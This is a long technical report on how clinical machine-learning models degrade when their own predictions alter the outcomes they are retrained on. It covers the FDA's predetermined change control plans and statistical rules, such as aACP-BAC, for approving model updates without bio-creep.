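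The second scenario matters to developers who have never used the first model. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data for the new mortality model, 404 followed a kidney injury within 72 hours. Preventing kidney injuries therefore also prevented between 18 and 185 deaths, depending on the rate. As in the COVID-19 replay, the problem barely changed the AUC, which fell only from 0.86 to 0.83 at a rate of 50%.

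The third scenario involves no retraining. Two models each make a prediction about the same patient, a doctor acts on one prediction, and the patient's condition changes, which makes the other prediction out of date. At the highest rate of use, this invalidated 5,841 of 23,053 kidney-injury predictions, or 25%. Effective accuracy also fell by 25%, almost by definition, because the measure counts every outdated prediction as a failure even if it would have proved right. Issuing new predictions after each change of treatment would solve this but require collecting new data each time.

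The simulation shows that contamination can seriously damage a model if warnings work as assumed. It can't show how often doctors follow warnings or how many lives this saves, and Vaid and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals rarely know either figure in advance. The study tested only models that give a yes-or-no answer from tables of patient data.

### When a false alarm comes true

Contamination can also make a model's mistakes look correct. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a model wrongly predicts that a patient is terminally ill, doctors switch to palliative care, and the patient dies, so the record now supports the prediction. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical case involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood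 outside the body. A model predicts 9% survival for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, but the hospital offers ECMO only to patients whose predicted survival is above 10%. These patients die without it, and the retrained model predicts 0% survival.

In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), Adam and colleagues simulated how such errors grow, using two decades of intensive care records. They assumed the worst case, in which every false alarm becomes a recorded death. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die anyway, and the model wrongly flags 20% of the other 900. The next training set then contains 280 deaths, 180 of them from false alarms.

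The model can appear stable or even improved when it is measured against these records. A silent trial, in which a hospital runs a model without showing anyone its predictions, cannot reveal the problem because nobody acts on them. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) shows that a model can keep its accuracy after release while harming patients, and that a decline in its ability to rank patients by risk may be a sign of benefit. A rule that retrains a model whenever its accuracy falls, and only then, could therefore leave a harmful model in use and retrain a helpful one.

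In Adam and colleagues' simulations, frequent updates on a sliding window did more damage than infrequent ones, because the window eventually dropped all the records from before the model was in use. This contrasts with lung transplants, where sliding windows helped. When the researchers kept the older records, update frequency made no significant difference. Simpler models also deteriorated less than large neural networks when false alarms were common, because they were less able to fit the corrupted labels.

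An editorial published with the Vaid study drew a parallel with language models, which collapse when trained repeatedly on their own output, according to the ACP Internist report *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). Training a chatbot on user ratings is a less extreme case, since people rate answers that earlier ratings may have shaped.

### Recording exposure and keeping some patients unexposed

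Vaid and colleagues mainly recommend recording which predictions staff acted on. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* (2023), Vaid asks health systems to track everyone affected by predictions. This is difficult, and according to the earlier version of the study, hospitals would have to stop using their models until the software that delivers predictions could also record how staff responded.

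With such a record, a developer can tell the model which patients had a prediction acted on, or leave those patients out of retraining. Neither method fully repaired the damage in the simulations. Models given the extra information relied on it too heavily and did worse on later patients. Leaving patients out makes deaths rarer in the training data, and without good records a developer would have to leave out everyone the model had flagged. For the mortality model with a specificity of 0.44, this would discard 90% of the deaths and 56% of the survivors. Dropping all flagged patients still worked best of the methods Adam and colleagues compared on intensive care data. A record made at the time is still useful, because software that tried to find the corrupted labels afterwards did no better than chance on one of their other datasets.

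A hospital can also withhold predictions from a random group of patients and use their outcomes to estimate the risk under usual care. As with a single quarter of transplants, 50 or 60 deaths in this group can be enough to recalibrate the model's intercept but not to refit the whole model.

The ethical objection to withholding predictions is that it may put patients at risk once doctors rely on them, as Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) point out in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. They compare this arrangement to a randomized trial that never ends. Hospitals could instead randomize whole wards, as Balcarcel and colleagues suggest for trials of new models, but such trials can take years, and the model may be out of date by the end.

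Doctors may also apply what they learn from alerts to patients in the unexposed group. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (2023) looked for this in a trial of alerts about drugs given to patients with kidney injury. The effect of the alerts did not shrink significantly as hospitals used them for longer or as doctors saw more of them, which is somewhat reassuring but does not rule out a small spillover. Past patients are a poor substitute for an unexposed group. Before the trial, 16.8% of comparable patients had one of the bad outcomes it counted, compared with 26.8% of its control group during the pandemic.

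### Adding back the prevented deaths

If a hospital can't withhold predictions, it can try to estimate how many deaths they prevented. Ansari and colleagues derive corrections for several measures of performance. For the share of flagged patients who would have died without the model, the formula is

corrected share = observed share − (effect of the model on the overall death rate) / (share of patients flagged)

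Suppose the 1,000 patients in the earlier example are the only ones flagged among 10,000 admissions, and 20% of these flagged patients die in year 1. If treatment lowers their risk by 20 percentage points and nobody received it before, the model lowers the overall death rate by 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02. The corrected share is 0.20 + 0.02/0.10 = 0.40, which is the true risk under usual care.

In simulations where use of the treatment had risen by 16 percentage points, uncorrected figures understated the share by about 65% in relative terms, while corrected figures stayed close to the true value. The treatment's effect is hard to estimate because doctors treat sicker patients more often. An estimate from ordinary records must account for everything that influenced both treatment and survival, and no test can confirm that it does. The method also assumes that a model changes care only through its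 alerts. The neglect that Vaid and colleagues simulated would violate that assumption, because the absence of an alert would also change care.

This corrects the assessment of a model but doesn't change its training data. A more thorough approach is to build a model that predicts each patient's risk under different treatments, much as Lenert and colleagues recommended in 2019. Balcarcel and colleagues note that such models ideally need data from randomized trials.

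### Monitoring when predictions change outcomes

Jean Feng, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, has worked with US Food and Drug Administration staff on detecting when a model's performance declines under these conditions. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) proposes watching only untreated patients, because treatment has not altered their outcomes. These patients are mostly low-risk, so the model's average error on them is a poor guide to its error on other patients. The method therefore compares patients with the same predicted risk, adds up the differences between predictions and outcomes, and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit.

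The comparison is valid if treatment depends only on recorded information, such as the prediction. It is also valid if doctors use unrecorded information, as long as the resulting bias stays constant over time. Outcomes used to update the model must not also be used to monitor it, and the same rule applies to an anchor set.

Feng and colleagues found that doctors' trust in the model can delay an alarm. If doctors treat nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, few high-risk patients remain to be monitored, and a change that mainly affects them takes much longer to detect. Retraining also delays alarms, and after a large simulated change, the median alarm came 80 patients later for a model that kept retraining than for a fixed one. After a small change, the alarm sounded in fewer than half of the runs, often because retraining had already repaired the model. In real records on nausea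 after surgery, a fixed model triggered an alarm during the pandemic, while a retrained one stayed well calibrated.

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) compare three criteria for raising an alarm in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*. Average accuracy is easy to explain but slow to reveal a problem. Separate limits for groups of patients are more sensitive, but each group needs enough data. The strictest criterion raises an alarm if predictions are too extreme for any group. It can detect changes fastest, but it may raise an alarm over a very small group or a model that was never well calibrated.

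### Evidence from models in use

There is still little evidence from real deployments. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) reports that, for a model used across the US Veterans Health Administration, false alarms increased over time and a smaller share of positive predictions proved correct. Either successful treatment or ordinary drift would produce this pattern.

*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. The researchers studied CHARTwatch, which has predicted deterioration among patients on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since 2020. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts to see what happened after 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the alerts. The researchers judged that an effective intervention rate of 10% best represented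 the model's performance, then simulated retraining the model.

In the Toronto study, each retraining lowered the AUC by less than 2%. Vaid and colleagues had found a 9.5% drop after one retraining at half that intervention rate, so contamination may be much milder in practice than in their simulation. However, the two studies used different hospitals, models and assumptions, and the Toronto researchers also simulated the retraining. They found that the losses accumulate, so if each were close to 2%, about five retrainings would lower the AUC as much as the single retraining in the earlier study.

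## The US system for approving a medical device's future changes in advance

If a model gets slightly worse each time a hospital retrains it, a regulator has a reason to examine every new version. But examining every version would delay corrections to a drifting model. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tries to avoid this delay by approving some changes in advance. A manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) along with its device, listing future changes and the tests each must pass. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

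Without a PCCP, manufacturers must generally make a new submission before any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. The three main submission routes are premarket approval, for the riskiest devices; 510(k), for devices substantially equivalent to one already on the market (the predicate); and De Novo, for new kinds of device that have no predicate but pose only a low or moderate risk. Manufacturers can include a PCCP in a submission by any of these routes.

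### From a discussion paper to law

The FDA proposed predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) in April 2019, in a discussion paper on medical software that uses machine learning. In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets a manufacturer make a change without a new submission if the change is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved or cleared. The FDA may also set performance requirements for the changes, require labels that explain them, and require the manufacturer to notify it or users if the changed device doesn't work as intended. FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, notes that section 515C applies to every kind of medical device.

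The FDA published draft guidance on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) for machine-learning devices in April 2023. It published the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), on December 4, 2024. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, found few differences between the two. The most noticeable was a new title, which covers all AI-enabled devices instead of only those that use machine learning.

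The FDA reissued the guidance on August 18, 2025, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. The agency's web page for this version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), does not list the changes. The FDA Group, a consultancy, reports in its newsletter that the agency removed references to the Biden administration's AI policies. The 2024 text has several, including definitions of AI and machine learning taken from Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and a citation of the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The FDA's summary of the 2025 version still describes a plan with the same three parts, so the reissue probably left the main rules unchanged.

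### What goes into a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change, the reason for it, and how the device should perform afterwards. The changes might include retraining the model on new data, accepting images from another make of scanner, or improving performance for a patient group on which the manufacturer previously had too little data. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test, so "We will improve the model as new data arrive" would be too vague.

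The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change. The FDA provides a checklist of 83 questions about the protocol's four components, though not every question applies to every device.

| Component | What the manufacturer must explain | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | How it will collect data, establish the correct answers and keep test data separate | 29 |
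| Retraining | Which parts of the model may change, and what will trigger retraining | 7 |
| Performance evaluation | Which measures, statistical tests and pass marks it will use | 20 |
| Update procedures | How it will release new versions, inform users and monitor results | 27 |

The third part is the impact assessment, which covers the benefits and risks of each change, the effects of one change on another, and the cumulative effect of all the changes. The FDA also suggests a table that links each planned change to its methods. Two changes might rely on the same data collection but need different performance tests, and the table would show a reviewer which test applies to each change.

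Only seven of the 83 questions concern retraining itself. Most are about the evidence that goes into a new version and the checks that follow, which a reviewer can assess without knowing every detail of the training method.

Among its questions about performance, the FDA asks whether the device and the reference standard, meaning the best available record of each patient's true condition, tend to make the same mistakes. This question is especially relevant to models that help to label their own data. Suppose a device and a panel of doctors each misjudge 10% of X-rays when deciding whether a feeding tube is in the right place. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 82% of the images (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they misjudge the same images, they agree on all of them, and the device appears perfect although it is wrong 10% of the time. A reward model tested on its own labels would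 have this problem in its most extreme form.

The FDA's 83-question checklist does not directly address feedback contamination, in which the device itself alters the outcomes that the manufacturer plans to use to retrain it. The checklist covers how manufacturers will keep their data relevant as clinical practice changes and how they will reduce bias in new data, but a manufacturer could answer every question and still retrain on contaminated data.

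### Testing each new version

Manufacturers must be able to show that a new version works on data that played no part in its development. The FDA recommends keeping the test data away from developers entirely, and generally collecting them at different sites from the training data. Frequent updates make it harder to keep the test data independent. Developers learn something about the test data from each set of results, and if they keep adjusting the model in response, it may come to fit those particular cases. The FDA asks manufacturers who reuse test data how they will prevent this, but lets them choose the method. They could add new cases for each test or tell developers only whether a version passed. An anchor set for a reward model would need similar protection.

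The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. Comparing only with the last version could let small losses accumulate over a series of updates, a problem known as bio-creep, while comparing only with the original could miss the loss of later improvements. For example, if a device originally detected 90% of cases and updates raised this to 95%, a new version that detects 91% would beat the original but miss more cases than the version hospitals already use.

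Section 515C also requires a manufacturer using the 510(k) route to compare its device with the version of the predicate that the FDA authorized, without changes later made under the predicate's plan. Otherwise, an unreviewed update to one company's device could become the standard for judging another's. The modified version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

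If a new version fails its performance test, the manufacturer should record the failure and withhold the change. The manufacturer may repeat the test if an investigation finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan, such as a fault in the testing equipment. This exception is reasonable, but it relies on an honest investigation, because a manufacturer that can always find an outside cause can keep testing until a version passes.

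The plan should also state what will trigger retraining. The FDA's examples are a certain quantity of new data, observed drift, and a fixed interval. Stating the trigger in advance makes it possible to check whether the manufacturer followed it, but the trigger may still be a poor one. Refitting the lung transplant model every quarter would have followed a clear schedule but ruined its calibration, and the performance test would have had to stop the bad versions.

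### An alarm for intensive care

The FDA illustrates these rules with six hypothetical devices. One is software for intensive care that analyses heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The retrained model must raise significantly fewer false alarms than the original. Its sensitivity (the share of unstable episodes it detects) must not fall below the original's by more than the non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss that counts as acceptable.

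The FDA leaves the numbers blank. Suppose that the original sensitivity is 90% and the margin is 3 percentage points. A common way to run the test is to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the new sensitivity and require its lower end to be above 87%:

s − 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n) > 0.90 − 0.03

where s is the new version's sensitivity and n is the number of unstable episodes in the test data. (This treats the original 90% as known exactly, which simplifies the calculation.) If the retrained model detects 890 of 1,000 episodes, s is 0.89 and the lower end is 0.871, so the model passes. If it detects 356 of 400 episodes, its sensitivity is also 89%, but the lower end is 0.859 and the model fails. With fewer episodes, the manufacturer cannot rule out an unacceptable loss.

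If the model passes and false alarms have fallen enough, the manufacturer can release it, update the label and inform users without asking the FDA. The new version may still miss ten more episodes per thousand than the old one. The FDA accepted that risk in return for fewer false alarms when it authorized the margin.

In the second version of the example, the manufacturer retrains the model and finds that sensitivity and the false alarm rate are unchanged. However, the model can now predict instability before it begins, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this. The change needs a new submission because the plan covers detection only and contains no method for testing predictions about the future. The discovery may be valuable, but a doctor would use an early warning differently from an alarm about a patient who is already unstable, and nobody has assessed the risks of that use. (This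 model also falls short of the plan's own target, since false alarms haven't fallen.)

A change can also fall outside the plan because of how the manufacturer carries it out. In another of the FDA's examples, the plan for software that recommends ventilator settings allows retraining for patients with a particular condition, but the manufacturer has to depart from the protocol by using a different reference standard. The manufacturer therefore needs a new submission, even though the FDA had authorized the retraining itself. By the same logic, a developer whose plan called for a panel of human experts could not replace the panel with an AI judge and retrain without new approval.

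### Keeping to the purpose and the plan

Every change under a PCCP must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA generally expects the indications for use, which specify the condition and the patients, to stay the same too. It allows some exceptions, such as naming an additional device that works with the software. The FDA's reason for the general rule is that reviewers would find it hard to judge in advance whether a device would be safe for a new purpose.

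Changing the plan itself normally requires another review. A manufacturer that wants a wider margin or a new kind of training data must submit the revised plan, preferably with the changes marked. If the device is otherwise much the same, reviewers concentrate on the revisions. An authorized plan applies only to the version of the device that the FDA authorized with it. According to the FDA webinar, a manufacturer that makes a significant change outside the plan must seek authorization for the modified device and establish a plan for it again.

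The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers may propose other ways to meet the law's requirements. But once the FDA has authorized a plan, departing from it generally makes the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can seize the device or seek a court order to stop its sale. A manufacturer may still skip a planned change or submit it for ordinary review.

Users should know about each update, though they don't have to approve it. The FDA recommends that labels disclose that a device has a PCCP and describe the changes made so far, the data behind them and the device's current performance. Its checklist includes whether users can refuse an update and whether the manufacturer has criteria for returning to an earlier version. The FDA also asks whether the manufacturer will run old patient data through the new model and tell patients if their results differ in a clinically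 important way. This would help when an update makes a patient's calculated risk jump, as QRISK's yearly revisions can.

### Automatic updates and local versions

The FDA calls an update automatic if software carries it out, and manual if any step requires a person to act, review or decide. An update would therefore be manual if a system collected the data, retrained the model and tested it without help, but an employee had to approve the release. Reward models of degrees two and three could count as either, depending on whether staff must approve each new version.

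The guidance covers both kinds, but the FDA is cautious about automatic updates. The agency "will consider" plans that include them, taking into account the device's benefits and risks, the particular changes, and its own experience with such plans. It suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on automatic updates and discuss them with reviewers before applying. For the lung transplant model, software might be allowed to recalibrate the intercept every quarter but never move it more than 0.4 in log-odds from its original value. That range would have been enough to correct the drift of about 0.35. A person would have to handle any larger shift or any change to the other parameters.

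It is unclear whether the FDA has authorized any plan for fully automatic updates. The guidance names no such device, and none of its hypothetical examples describes software that releases its own updates. The FDA refers to its "experience applying this policy" to plans with automatic changes, which could mean that it had already reviewed such plans or that it expected to. Even if it had reviewed some, it may not have authorized any. The system is good evidence that a regulator can approve future changes in advance, but weak evidence that it can do so when no person checks the result.

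The FDA allows both global updates, which give every customer the same new version, and local updates, which adapt the device to one hospital or even one patient. The plan for a local update must state which local conditions justify it. In the ventilator example, the manufacturer retrains the software for particular sites and releases the retrained versions only at those sites.

Local versions are harder to supervise. A company that updated its software separately for 50 hospitals every quarter would produce 200 versions a year, each needing its own test, label and monitoring. Each version would also have data from fewer patients, and even the national transplant data were too sparse for quarterly refits. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) warns manufacturers to consider how global and local changes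 will interact. For instance, a global update could overwrite a local correction or add to it. Some countries may not permit local changes.

According to The FDA Group, Mosaic Clinical Technologies asked the FDA in a recent petition how it will treat vision language models, which interpret both images and text, when the company selling them expects hospitals to fine-tune them on their own data. Mosaic wants to know whether the model as sold is a finished device, which might need clearance, or only a component. If it is a component, someone else would be responsible for the version that doctors eventually use.

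### Why so few devices have a plan

Of 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, only 43, or 5.4%, had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Of those 43, 72% reported all four recommended elements, which are apparently the items the FDA wants in public summaries: the planned changes, the testing methods, the performance requirements and how users will learn of changes. The other 28% left out at least one, so their users may have had no way to learn which changes to expect or how the manufacturer would test them.

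These figures count plans rather than updates, so some of the 43 devices may have changed several times and others may never have changed. When a manufacturer follows its plan, it records each change in its own files and does not need to submit it to the FDA. The agency receives a summary if the manufacturer later applies for something else.

Uptake is probably low partly because the system is new. The FDA accepted PCCPs before the 2022 law, as the professional society RAPS notes in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, but it didn't issue its final guidance until December 2024. Many manufacturers would have designed their devices and planned their submissions before then.

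Cost is another likely reason. A manufacturer must plan its changes, assess their risks and choose its tests before it knows how the device will perform in use. IMDRF acknowledges that this takes time, raises initial costs and may delay the launch. It suggests adding the plan when the manufacturer first needs authorization for a change, rather than in the first submission. This is sensible advice, and if manufacturers are following it, more plans may appear as they revise their devices of 2023 to 2025.

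The FDA's review process may also encourage companies to drop their plans. If reviewers find problems with a PCCP that the manufacturer cannot resolve, the FDA may authorize the device once the manufacturer withdraws the plan. A company that urgently needs to start selling its device has a reason to withdraw it. Other companies may not need a plan because they don't intend to retrain their models, or because they expect to make only changes too minor to need a submission.

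A plan that the FDA accepts may be of little use abroad. Some countries don't accept such plans, and those that do may disagree about which changes need authorization. EU law has its own provisions for pre-determined changes. A company that sells the same software in several markets may have to hold back an update that its US plan allows, or maintain different versions.

### International principles and generative AI

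The FDA has tried to reduce these differences. Together with Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), it agreed on five guiding principles, which the MHRA published as *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. IMDRF cites this joint work and also sets out five principles. A plan should be focused and bounded, based on risk, based on evidence, transparent, and designed with the device's whole life in mind.

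Principles this broad are easier for regulators to agree on, but they leave the difficult choices open. "Focused and bounded" does not specify how much sensitivity a manufacturer may give up for fewer false alarms. The rest of the IMDRF document is more specific. It has the same three-part plan as the FDA's and calls for numerical pass marks that are statistically sound and clinically meaningful. It also recommends monitoring the cumulative effect of changes but, unlike the FDA, does not recommend testing each version against the one immediately before it.

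On August 18, 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI. The paper contains 26 questions for the public and is not guidance, as Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target*. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* describes a proposal to set requirements according to how serious a device's medical use is and how independently the device acts. Before approval, a device would undergo a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on the training of doctors, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. By November 2026, the paper had received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

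The discussion paper also raises the possibility that manufacturers will need to monitor the foundation model, the general-purpose model on which they built their device. A PCCP covers changes that the device's manufacturer has planned, but another company often supplies the foundation model. If the supplier revises it, the device may behave differently even though its manufacturer has changed nothing. The manufacturer could reduce this risk by using a fixed checkpoint, provided that the supplier keeps it available, and by treating a move to a newer one as a change that must pass the plan's tests.

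## How a series of acceptable updates can make a model worse

The non-inferiority margin in a change-control plan lets a new version be slightly worse than the old one, because no test of limited size can prove that two versions are equally good. But a plan can cover many updates, and the small losses can add up, which is called bio-creep.

The term comes from drug research. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* (2020) illustrates the problem with four successive trials, each comparing a new treatment with the one accepted in the previous trial. If each accepted treatment is slightly less effective than the last, the fourth can be 40% less effective than the original. Careless trials make this more likely. If 10% of patients in each group take the other group's treatment, the two treatments look more alike, and the chance of wrongly accepting the new one can rise from 2.5% to between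 8% and 10%. Careless raters would make two reward models look more alike in the same way. For migraine drugs, *A victim of its own progress* (2026) recommends basing the margin partly on the older drug's original trials against placebo, so that the standard doesn't fall with each generation of drugs.

### What counts as an acceptable update

The FDA's 2019 discussion paper didn't specify what rule a manufacturer's plan should use to accept updates. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) compared several automatic approval rules. It treats each decision as a hypothesis test that starts from the assumption that the proposed version is unacceptable. The rule approves the version only if the data are strong enough to reject that assumption.

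An update is acceptable if no endpoint gets worse by more than a margin ε and at least one endpoint gets better:

new score ≥ old score − ε on every endpoint, and new score > old score on at least one

An endpoint is a measure of performance, such as sensitivity or specificity. With a margin of zero, a manufacturer could never give up a little sensitivity for a large gain in specificity. A positive margin allows this, but it also makes bio-creep possible.

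Suppose the margin is 0.05 and a device starts with sensitivity and specificity of 0.80. Each update lowers one endpoint by 0.025 and raises the other by 0.0125, alternating which one it lowers.

| Updates so far | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8000 | 0.8000 |
| 1 | 0.7750 | 0.8125 |
| 2 | 0.7875 | 0.7875 |
| 10 | 0.7375 | 0.7375 |
| 20 | 0.6750 | 0.6750 |

Each update is acceptable compared with the version before it, because one endpoint improves and the loss on the other is only half the margin. After two updates, however, the device is worse than the original on both endpoints. After 20, both have fallen by 0.125, two and a half times the margin.

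A series of acceptable updates can make a model worse without anyone intending it. A manufacturer might use fewer inputs to make a device cheaper, or repeatedly fit its model too closely to the training data. Feng and colleagues consider the danger greater for software than for drugs because companies can change software so quickly.

### Which earlier version to test against

The simplest rule approves every update. A rule called Reset tests each candidate against the last approved version, so it can approve every step of the decline in the table. A rule called Baseline tests each candidate against the first version instead. This stops the decline in the example, but once a device has improved, Baseline still allows it to lose most of that improvement.

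Testing each update against both the original version and the previous one, as the FDA recommends, can still miss a decline from the best version. Suppose early updates raise both endpoints from 0.80 to 0.90, and the alternating trades then begin. After 12 trades, both endpoints are down to 0.825. Each version was acceptable compared with the one before it and better than the original, but a comparison with the version that scored 0.90 would show that three quarters of the improvement has been lost.

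Manufacturers already check updates against both fixed targets and the previous version. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (2026) describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity, and the developers also checked that it was non-inferior to the previous version for subgroups of patients, meaning not worse by more than a set margin. Such a check works well for one update, but the small losses it allows can add up over dozens.

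### Limiting the number of bad approvals

Feng and colleagues designed a rule called aACP-BAC (automatic algorithmic change protocol, bad approval count) to close the gap. It compares each candidate with every version approved so far. An approval is bad if the new version is an unacceptable update to at least one of them. The second update in the table would be a bad approval because it is worse than the original on both endpoints.

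More comparisons do not solve the problem of luck. A test at the 5% level can pass up to one in 20 unacceptable candidates, so a company that submits 100 of them may get five approved. For this reason, aACP-BAC limits the expected total of bad approvals over a moving window of W time steps:

BAC(T) = E[number of bad approvals from step T − W to step T]

Here E means the average over many repetitions of the whole process. Before testing candidate t, the rule sets α_t, the largest chance it will take of approving that candidate if it is unacceptable. It keeps the sum of these chances within a fixed budget α:

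BAC(T) ≤ sum of α_t over the window ≤ α

Suppose, for example, that a candidate is unacceptable compared with version 3. It can be approved only if it passes the comparison with version 3, and the chance of that is at most α_t. Requiring it to pass other comparisons as well can only lower this chance. Adding up the chances for all the candidates limits the expected number of bad approvals, which gives the first inequality. The second inequality holds because the rule allows no new tests once the budget has run out. Old tests eventually leave the window and free their share of the budget. Statisticians call this approach alpha-investing.

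Feng and colleagues used a budget of 0.2 and a window of 15 steps in their simulations, which allows an average of one bad approval in every five windows. In most simulations, a candidate could wait five steps or more while data accumulated. The rule divides α_t among these repeated looks at the data, so waiting does not give a bad candidate extra chances. With a wait of five steps, about 20 candidates share the budget at any time. If they share it equally, each is tested at a level of about 0.01, compared with 0.05 for Reset and Baseline. Good updates therefore need stronger evidence and often take longer to be approved. An infinite window would be stricter still, because the budget would never be replenished and approvals would eventually stop.

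### Earning budget through proven improvements

A second rule, aACP-BABR, gives more freedom to a company whose device is improving. The name stands for "bad approval and benchmark ratios". A benchmark is an approved version that a further test has shown to be superior to the previous benchmark, meaning no worse on any endpoint and better on at least one. Each new benchmark in the window increases the budget:

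sum of α_t over the window ≤ α × (1 + number of new benchmarks)

With α = 0.2, one benchmark raises the budget to 0.4 and two raise it to 0.6. The rule limits bad approvals in proportion to proven improvements, so it allows an occasional setback in a device that is getting better overall. A separate budget limits the number of false benchmarks.

Feng and colleagues considered rewarding approvals instead of benchmarks, but a company could then alternate between two versions of a device, one with better sensitivity and the other with better specificity. If each version is an acceptable update to the other, every switch would earn the company more budget without improving the device.

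### How the rules performed

The simulations covered developers of varying reliability. In the first, the developer proposed the trades from the worked example. In the second, proposals improved for 15 steps, then alternately worsened for 10 steps and improved for 10. In the third, the developer retrained a model on a growing dataset. In the fourth, each proposal was a large improvement. The table gives the average sensitivity of the version in use over 50 runs. Specificity followed the same pattern.

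| Rule | Gradual decline | Rises and falls | Growing dataset | Large improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.574 | 0.682 |
| Approve everything | not reported | 0.762 | 0.922 | 0.790 |
| Baseline | 0.781 | 0.766 | 0.845 | 0.779 |
| Reset | 0.761 | 0.791 | 0.840 | 0.771 |
| aACP-BAC | 0.784 | 0.787 | 0.825 | 0.753 |
| aACP-BABR | 0.784 | 0.787 | 0.825 | 0.757 |

When the proposed updates gradually got worse, the Reset rule approved about nine of them in 200 steps, and sensitivity fell from 0.788 to 0.715. The two rules with guarantees approved about one update each, and sensitivity ended at about 0.78.

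Reset did best when proposals rose and fell in quality. It made almost no bad approvals, probably because the declining versions got worse on both endpoints, with no gain on one to offset the loss on the other. It also approved good versions sooner than the stricter rules did. Baseline made up to 6.3 bad approvals per window here because even a declining version was often better than the original.

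Approving everything worked best when the developer's proposals were reliably good. Feng and colleagues conclude that their rules prevent bio-creep without much loss of useful updates. That is fair if the alternative is Reset, which led by less than 0.02 in the last two columns. Compared with approving everything, though, caution cost almost 0.10 in average sensitivity on the growing dataset. The loss came from delay, since all the updating rules ended that simulation with a sensitivity above 0.95. They also finished level when every proposal was a large improvement. (The text of the paper mentions a final gap of 4% between Reset and aACP-BABR in that simulation, but its table gives both a final sensitivity of 0.802.)

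The guarantees therefore have little downside if a developer sometimes proposes harmful updates, but a considerable downside if it never does. A regulator usually can't know in advance whether a developer will propose harmful updates.

### When the ranking of versions changes

All these guarantees assume a stable population and monitoring data that represent it. The assumption is less restrictive than it sounds, because the tests compare versions with each other. If patients become harder to diagnose and every version loses five points of sensitivity, the better version is still better. In a simulation of this kind of shift, aACP-BAC made no more bad approvals than it did with a stable population. When performance varies in this way, Feng and colleagues recommend analysing each period separately and then combining the results.

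The guarantee fails if the ranking itself keeps changing. In another simulation, each proposed version was worse than the current one on average, but their good and bad periods came at opposite times. aACP-BAC approved some versions during their good periods, and average sensitivity was 0.687, compared with 0.712 for never updating. Even defining an error is hard here, because an approval that looks bad at one step may look good at the next. Feng and colleagues advise checking that the ranking is reasonably constant before using either of their rules. This condition could be hard for reward models to meet, because which of two models is better may change from month to month if users' tastes shift between long and short answers.

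Representative data can be just as hard to get. Feng and colleagues give the example of a blood test for cancer. Its results would probably influence what patients and doctors do next, so it might be impossible to measure what would have happened without the test. The same feedback contamination affects intensive care models, and a larger sample would not remove it.

The main warning from the research behind *Rejoinder to Discussions* (2021) is that a rule for approving updates can look harmless and still allow bio-creep, in which a series of acceptable updates makes a model worse. This can happen even with a stable population and representative data. The research suggests using an automatic rule for quick updates and having human experts carry out a full review every couple of years. The rejoinder agrees with commentators that the work would need substantial extensions before anyone could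 tell whether such rules are safe in practice.

### Guarantees for a changing population

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) makes a weaker assumption than a stable population, namely that the population changes by only a limited amount from one period to the next. The method runs several approval strategies side by side, from trusting no model to approving every new one. After each period, it multiplies each strategy's weight by e^(−λ × loss), where loss measures the strategy's prediction errors and λ sets how fast the weights change. With λ = 1.6, roughly the value used in the simulations, a strategy with a loss of 0.1 gains 38% in weight relative to one with a loss of 0.3. After ten such periods, its relative weight has grown about 25-fold.

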